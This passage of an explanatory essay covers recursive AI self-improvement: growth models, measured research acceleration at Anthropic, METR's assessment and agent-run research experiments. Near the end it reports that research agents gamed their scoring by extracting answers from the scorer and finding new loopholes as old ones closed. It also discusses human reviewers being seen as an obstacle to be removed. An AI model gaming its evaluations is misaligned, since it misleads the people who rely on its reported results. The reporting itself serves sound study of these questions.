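The illustration assumes that each generation halves the remaining work, however advanced the technology already is. But research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI's help with research is strong enough to offset this.

Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training an AI to a given level takes less computing power. For example, matching the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text took about 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019. Efficiency affects its own future growth through two loops. In the self-feedback loop, what researchers already know makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the core feedback loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms.

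Three elasticities measure the strength of the loops:

- e₁ is the percentage change in the rate of improvement when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and AI's help stays the same.
- e₂ is the percentage change in AI capabilities when efficiency rises by 1 per cent.
- e₃ is the percentage change in the rate of improvement when AI capabilities rise by 1 per cent.

The strength of the core loop is e₂ × e₃, because an effect has to pass through both links. The total elasticity is the sum of the two loops, and progress accelerates by itself if

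e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. If efficiency doubles and researchers then add improvements twice as fast, the percentage growth rate stays the same.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate as efficiency rises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls | Progress slows down and fizzles out |
| Exactly 1 | Stays the same | Exponential growth |
| Above 1 | Rises | Self-sustaining acceleration |

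All of this assumes that outside inputs, including the number of human researchers, stay constant. In industries from farming to semiconductors, e₁ is well below 1, and studies of software and AI algorithms have also put it below 1. So without the core loop, a company needs more and more researchers to keep growth steady.

The elasticities can also change over time. If research taste stays scarce, for example, further improvements in coding add little, so e₃ falls. A shortage of chips for experiments has the same effect if experiments and AI capabilities are complements. A shortage of training data or training chips would lower e₂ instead. In this model, a human bottleneck lowers one of the elasticities, as any other bottleneck does.

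### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

To estimate the condition from data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three quantities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capabilities by combining many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past models, raising the score by one point takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency (the third quantity is 6.5, and 1/6.5 is about 0.15). The loop therefore sustains itself only if a one-point gain makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would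 have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic engineers estimated that AI speeds up their work about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (ln 4/16 ≈ 0.09). Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

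Cunningham and colleagues call this calibration very rough. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate and very likely too high, and it measures labour uplift, which is larger than the gain in overall research productivity. Both problems suggest that the true figure is below 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which the effect was probably growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest point may have a larger effect than the average one.

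The 15 per cent threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold. Changing only that number to tenfold raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9. The threshold may also be too low. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If this is now a large part of research spending, research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, and the return to research is lower than 1. AI companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

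### Why full automation may not be enough

The model above doesn't guarantee Good's intelligence explosion. Even if AI did every research task at least as well and as cheaply as people, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the AI workforce.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this race in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They asked whether progress would feed on itself if AI did all AI research and only the software improved, with no new chips. They considered it possible, on imperfect evidence. Both are also co-authors of the overview by Chan and colleagues, which uses newer estimates. In its model, software quality A improves at a rate of

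dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With full automation, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

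Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average them to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is about the current rate, progress is ten times as fast after roughly 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the doublings continued without end, they would take about 19 months in total, close to the 18 months in the illustration without people.

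If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take 15 per cent longer than the last, and research without people would gradually slow down. The data don't exclude this, because the uncertainty ranges for two of the three areas extend below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and this would make them too low.

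### Whether acceleration can start with people in the loop

Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require full automation, at least at the start, because the definition only requires that the human workforce doesn't grow. How much it matters that people stay involved depends on whether other work can make up for theirs.

The Cobb-Douglas case is the middle case between substitutes and complements. Suppose that in this case 1 per cent more AI labour adds S per cent to total research labour. With Chan and colleagues' values, the growth rate rises whenever S × 1.40 is more than 1.01, which means S must be above about 0.72. Growth could therefore start accelerating while people still account for over a quarter of labour's contribution, and nothing in the mathematics would stop the acceleration.

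People's work matters much more if it complements the AI's. The next table, another illustration, uses the same λ and β with the substitution formula at ρ = −1, the value that corresponds to Amdahl's law. Human work stays constant while AI labour grows with software quality.

| AI's share of the work at the start | Growth in AI labour by the time progress is fastest | Fastest pace (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
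| 90% | 3.5-fold | 1.2 |
| 99% | 38-fold | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 386-fold | 6.5 |
| 99.99% | about 3,900-fold | 16 |
| 100% | no peak | no limit |

In every row but the last, progress accelerates, peaks and then slows, because the fixed amount of human work limits the research workforce while improvements keep getting harder to find. Removing the last human step makes the acceleration open-ended. This counts against the view that human involvement only sets the pace, since going from 99.99 to 100 per cent automation also changes whether progress eventually slows. But a company at 99.99 per cent could already be progressing 16 times as fast as before, so keeping people involved would do little to prevent fast progress.

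The table also keeps AI's share of the work fixed, but in practice that share has been rising. A company that raised it from 90 to 99 and then to 99.9 per cent in time would never reach the peaks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The paper also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research, with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, leads to singular growth within six years, even if people still do nearly all the research outside software.

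### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for acceleration that starts and then stops. They think spurts are very likely, because AI will help with some parts of model development much more than with others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can only improve one of them. By Amdahl's law, no improvement to that process can make training more than twice as efficient overall. The self-improvement loop may be strong enough to accelerate while the improvable process still uses a lot of computing power, but it later stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

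A spurt can also end because a technique is close to its limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already uses them at 50 per cent efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient.

AI will probably speed up tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. A new model architecture is harder to check, because its benefits may show up only in a large training run. A spurt could therefore end when progress depends on judging results that quick tests can't settle. People now do much of that judging, so a company in the middle of a spurt might see its human reviewers as the only remaining obstacle. Removing them would prolong the spurt only if AI systems could make those judgements well.

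Progress could also be uneven. The core loop needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, but that AI may not be good at the broader work that matters to the rest of the economy. Algorithms, software and parts of mathematics might then advance very quickly while fields with slower or less clear feedback lag behind.

### Limits that remain without people

Limited computing power could cap the acceleration whether or not people take part. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out how an economist would argue this. If labour and computing power are mild complements (ρ = −0.2), an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast on today's chips. If that ceiling exists, removing people helps a company approach it but can't make progress accelerate endlessly.

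Whether the ceiling exists depends on how far small experiments can replace large ones. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone can't cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

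Coordination is another possible limit. OpenAI has enough chips to generate around 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and an AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does expert-level research at a similar running cost, one company could have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that AI companies employ now. Standard models assume that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is.

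Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has the same problem, since some parts of an experiment can't start until earlier parts finish. Researchers also need to avoid duplicating each other's work and to learn from each other's results. In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals the available workforce or the workforce that current methods can coordinate, whichever is smaller.

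The outcome depends on how fast those methods improve. If they improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard prediction of an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Full automation would then change only the pace of growth, as the pace-only view predicts.

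Replacing people could make coordination easier. Copies of an AI system can share code, experiment logs and context without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-off jump in how many can work together. But the copies also share biases, and "a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer" to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr together. Trammell expects later AI teams to become more diverse than human ones. An experiment could give increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, and record the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

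### When improvements reproduce

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the question in the way an epidemiologist would. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. In the same way, AI research amplifies itself if a small gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next round. Burtsev's reproduction number is

R = χ × a / σ

Whether gains grow or die out depends on R = aχ/σ. Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost, χ is the share of that benefit, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. If a is 3 and σ is 2, gains die out when half of the benefit survives (R = 0.75) and grow when 80 per cent survives (R = 1.2).

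This separates fast progress from self-amplifying progress. More staff or more chips can speed up research without changing R. In Burtsev's simulations, progress from a level labelled AGI to a much higher one labelled superintelligence takes 72 years with no feedback, 53 years with weak feedback that never lifts R above 1, and less than six months with the strongest feedback. In an intermediate scenario, R rises slightly above 1 and drops below it again well before the AGI level, but AGI arrives after 13 years instead of 24. Burtsev chose the parameter values to show what the model can do, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ.

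The delay between an improvement and the better research ability it produces does not affect whether R is above 1. It limits how quickly gains can amplify, because a small gain can grow at most R-fold during one delay. Suppose the delay is six months, including one month in which results wait for an approval that people always give. Removing that step shortens the delay to five months and leaves R unchanged, so human steps of this kind affect only the pace of self-improvement.

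Companies can also amplify each other's progress. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains 0.4 from the other's work. Their combined R is 1.1, so improvements grow across the pair, although they would die out at either company alone. A company that keeps people in its own loop may therefore still be part of a self-amplifying process.

Reviewers who do more than add delay also affect χ. Burtsev points out that χ can be high with many people involved, if they evaluate and integrate the AI's work efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous process whose results fail evaluation. If reviewers reject good ideas or let them pile up, replacing the reviewers could raise χ from 0.6 to 0.8 and, in the example above, R from 0.9 to 1.2. If the process relies on reviewers to get good results into the next model and keep worthless ones out, removing them would shorten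 each cycle but could lower R from 1.2 to 0.9, in which case the gains from successive cycles would no longer build on each other.

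## What has been measured inside AI companies

Most of the published data on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic. The company released internal figures in June 2026 and let METR examine its records between August and October. People still chose problems and approved results throughout.

### Claude's share of the code

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure counts lines that reach production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Company leaders have given a higher estimate of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

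The typical engineer also merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude began to work on its own for longer stretches.

Together, the two figures suggest that 80 per cent is too low. If engineers wrote the remaining fifth by hand, they would be writing 1.6 times as much code as in 2024, because total volume has grown 8 times. That is hard to believe of a company where one employee reported writing none for about five months. Much of that fifth is probably code that Anthropic failed to trace to Claude or files that ordinary software produces automatically, both of which Anthropic mentions.

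By contrast, Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same work. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years, because it would never have spent that long on them. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

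### Staff estimates of their own output

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could have without AI. The question covered only projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which excluded extras such as the 800 fixes. Anthropic finds large gains plausible but expects the true figure in March was somewhat lower.

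Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that with a true fourfold gain, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. The post considers a gain this large very unlikely.

People also judge their own speed badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools. The attempt gave no reliable answer, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Those who refused probably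 gained the most from AI, so the results would have understated its benefit. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

Anthropic's earlier surveys had more basic problems. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence about risk, but agreed on other grounds that the risk from the model in question was very low.

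By October, Anthropic staff's estimates of the gain from the best internal model averaged about 12 times in informal emoji polls on Slack. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The rise from 4 to 12 may reflect better models, but the polling methods also differed.

### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Measures of code and output capture little of people's judgement, which is where they are supposed to contribute more than time. To test judgement, Anthropic collected Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had investigated an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before eventually getting back on track. It then showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and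 asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

| Moments tested | Number | Share in which AI's step was better |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had gone astray | 129 | 51% for the best model of November 2025, 64% for the best model of April 2026 |
| The researcher's step was already strong | 127 | About 20% across the models |

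The 64 per cent does not mean that Mythos Preview chooses better than researchers do, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement. Any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. The second set tested whether the judge simply favoured AI answers. The judge did not favour them there, which makes the 64 per cent more credible as a measure of how well AI does when people go wrong.

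Neither set shows who chooses better overall, because that depends on how often researchers go wrong. If every moment belonged to one of the two kinds, and the model chose better in 64 per cent of those where researchers went wrong and 20 per cent of the rest, researchers would have to go wrong in over 68 per cent of all moments for the model to choose better more than half the time (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50). Researchers who went wrong that often would rarely finish anything, so people probably still chose better on average in early 2026.

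This is direct evidence on the third premise of the pace-only view, that people contribute nothing AI systems won't eventually supply. In early 2026 people were still contributing something, because replacing all their choices with the model's would have fixed some bad steps but spoiled many good ones. But the best model's score rose by 13 percentage points in five months. If it rose similarly at moments when people choose well, the human advantage is shrinking, but Anthropic gives only one figure for those moments.

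The judge also had information on where the researcher's step led, but had to estimate where the model's would have led, because nobody took it. The test covers only single steps within an investigation, not the choice of what to investigate.

AI's lead is much clearer when people set the goal and the test in advance. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't translate into faster training of real models.

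### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) directly addresses how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which none of these figures measures. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method: staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

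METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The data included unreleased models, and METR knew when most employees first got access to each one. METR did not test these models itself.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
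| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, most of which Brinsa reports fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on its team agreed with that judgement.

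Scores from newer, unreleased internal models make a lasting change in the rate of improvement more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that with public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and otherwise rose at the old rate. There may still have been a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well.

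All these analyses compare an earlier pace with a later one. A single change of pace, even a lasting one, differs from the self-sustaining acceleration in the economic models, where the pace keeps rising. The size of the change is so uncertain that a year of data after it is not enough to tell the two apart.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but AI now lets them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

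Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This is a reason for caution, because it shows that a new technique can nearly double the rate of improvement without AI doing the research. The finding also makes the recent acceleration more impressive, because METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and already includes most of the benefit from reasoning models.

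METR's two central guesses are that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and that AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase. If both are right, other factors supply the remaining 20 per cent, so without AI Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. The progress multiplier from AI is therefore 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

Anthropic had reached a similar figure. Its August 2026 Risk Report, as Benzinga (2026) describes it, stated that AI made internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its tests were saturating. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*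 (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this material because it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

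The redactions matter most for METR's finding on bottlenecks, which bears most directly on human steps. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the analysis of individual bottlenecks is redacted, so outsiders can't tell how METR weighed human review and judgement against other constraints, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. The finding is compatible with Anthropic's statement that code review has become a bottleneck, because review can slow AI development without stopping it from accelerating.

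METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR added that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

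If AI has about doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by considerably more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a four-step argument to work out how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

| Quantity | Increase | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress in capabilities | 2 times | METR's estimate is right |
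| Progress in algorithms | 2 to 3 times | Training compute kept growing at its old rate |
| Labour uplift needed to reach this pace | 4 to 9 times | Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally |
| Labour uplift needed to keep it up until October 2026 | About 10 times | Improvements get harder to find |

The second step follows from treating capabilities as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, three times as much as before. If algorithms had originally supplied two thirds of the growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

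For the third step, Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function in which research output equals the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power for experiments. Without extra computing power, doubling the output takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much.

The last step accounts for improvements getting harder to find, which happens sooner when research is faster. Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to make up for this, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift needed is about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

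Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers having ten days for every day that passes outside. The tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold gain from the Slack polls, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the polls are unreliable and the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included other developers' models, algorithms would have to improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast under the same method. Squaring those numbers gives a labour uplift of about 2.6 to 3.2, before any allowance for diminishing returns.

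The third assumption matters almost as much. If labour counted for slightly more than computing power, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the top of the range would fall from 9 to about 7.4. If its exponent were only a third, the top would rise to 27, which would look implausible enough to cast doubt on METR's estimate. Cotra also infers, in the subtitle, that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single year's doubling doesn't show whether it would compound, which is the open question in the economic models.

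### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Kwa starts from the other end, with the eightfold increase in code, and asks how much more research each person at Anthropic gets done. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI gives them no help with anything else. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift is then

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The answer ought to depend on whether code and other work are complements or substitutes, since extra code is worth little if researchers lack time to think about the results. Surprisingly, it barely does. This table uses the same ρ as before, with lower values for stronger complements:

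| ρ | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| approaching 0 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers spend less time on code once AI makes it faster to write, and more on the work that limits their progress. They would then produce 8 times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers move into coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the extra code. These effects almost cancel out, so the implied overall speed-up in research is similar in both cases. This is partly luck, because they cancel best when code output grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8.

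The eightfold increase is also more than the most extreme kind of human bottleneck would allow. If each piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, instant coding would at most let researchers spend all their time on the other half of the job. They would do twice as much of it and need only twice as much code. Either the other work limits research less strictly than this, or people are merging code that their research doesn't need.

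The second possibility is the main weakness of the calculation, because Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time to make the most progress. They may instead write code because it has become fun, or build things that are barely useful. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a web page that shows how a project's tasks depend on each other. One reader replied to Kwa that people can test more product ideas now that code is easier to produce, but find good ones about as often as before. If that is true of research, the extra code mostly helps people reject more bad ideas.

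AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers with AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines as developers without it. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as human code, the true increase is about 4.4-fold. With this correction for length, Kwa's more detailed version of the model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 without it.

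The figure may also be too low. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone and thinks it is probably above 2, though others at METR disagree.

Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 conflict less than they appear to, because Kwa's figure is for the second quarter of 2026 and counts only help with coding, while Cotra's is for October and counts help with all tasks. Kwa also measures what goes into research and has to assume that the extra code is worth something, while Cotra measures what comes out and has to assume that AI caused the increase. Models improved between the spring and October, but a fourfold rise in uplift within about half a year would still be very fast, and Cotra's figure may well be too high.

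Kwa also converts labour uplift into research speed, using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. Under this formula, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 would double its speed. Cotra's requirement is much higher because it covers the overall pace of capability gains, which partly come from training compute that AI hasn't sped up, and because it allows for improvements getting harder to find.

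### Figures from other companies

Less data is available from Anthropic's competitors. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at its subsidiary Google. That is below Anthropic's 80 per cent, but the two companies may not count in the same way, and neither figure shows how closely people directed or edited the code. The share of code changes that AI makes from start to finish with little human interaction would be more useful for this dispute. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in computing power for internal coding models shows how quickly it has adopted AI, but not how much faster its research has become.

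Evidence from outside the companies suggests that the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Anthropic reports that this length now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, a rate about 1.75 times as fast. In a METR survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers, participants estimated their own uplift at around 2, half of what Anthropic's staff reported in March. Anthropic's higher figure could come from better internal models, more computing power to run them, or greater enthusiasm among its staff.

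### Speed with people still in the loop

Claude's growing share of the work and the faster improvement of Anthropic's models support the pace-only view's premise that human steps take time. They also fit the threshold view, because people still carried out the steps where they could reject a result or stop the work. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". No one has observed a company where humans do none of the work, and extending the trend to that point assumes that nothing important changes along the way.

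Benchmarks are also a poor way to detect what a company would lose without people. They consist mostly of well-specified tasks with answers that a computer can check, and these are the tasks where a fixed test can most easily replace human judgement. If Anthropic stopped having people choose its research directions and its models slowly got worse at work that is hard to grade, the index could keep rising at the same rate or faster.

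Anthropic also measures how often its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude, which bears more directly on the dispute. They do so less and less often, including on the most open-ended tasks, where Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76 per cent. If Claude is making fewer mistakes, people no longer need to step in as often. But they would also step in less if they were checking less carefully. The success rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because another copy of Claude judges whether a session succeeded and counts the absence of corrections towards success. Anthropic could find out by having people who weren't involved review in detail a random sample of sessions that nobody corrected.

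## Experiments in which AI agents do the research without people

People were always involved in the work at Anthropic, so the company's records can't show how AI systems perform without human intervention. Several experiments from 2026 come closer to showing this. Researchers set a problem and a way to score the answers, then left AI agents to propose changes, run experiments and decide what to try next.

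### Weak models teaching stronger ones

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a strong model can learn a task well when its only teacher is a weaker model. A solution would help people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The score, "performance gap recovered", measures how far the strong model gets from its teacher's level (0) towards the level it would reach by learning from correct answers (1). For example, suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right and the strong model would get 80 per cent right if it learned from correct answers. If it gets 75 per cent right after learning from the teacher, the score is 0.75.

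The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents then recovered 0.97 of it in five days. The agents worked in parallel and shared findings and code through a forum. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

The agents had advantages in this comparison. They could invent new methods and start from the researchers' code, while the people only tuned methods from earlier papers. The two people also worked only 112 hours in total, in eight-hour days over a week. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and use the results to guide their search, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. But these advantages can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 0.23 and 0.97. Each agent cost only $22 an hour.

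People chose the problem, the data and the scoring method, and gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. In early trials, however, agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps than when the agents planned their own work.

The results transferred only in part. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another good one failed on code. The researchers then used Anthropic's production training system to test a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a method that had earlier recovered 0.78 of the gap. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they set it up badly, and they don't report trying the best method at that scale. The test is therefore weak evidence that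 the agents' ideas fail on production models.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could ignore the teacher. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers closed some loopholes, the agents found others. If nobody had looked at the methods behind the scores, the tricks would have been counted as progress.

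### Ten measurable alignment failures

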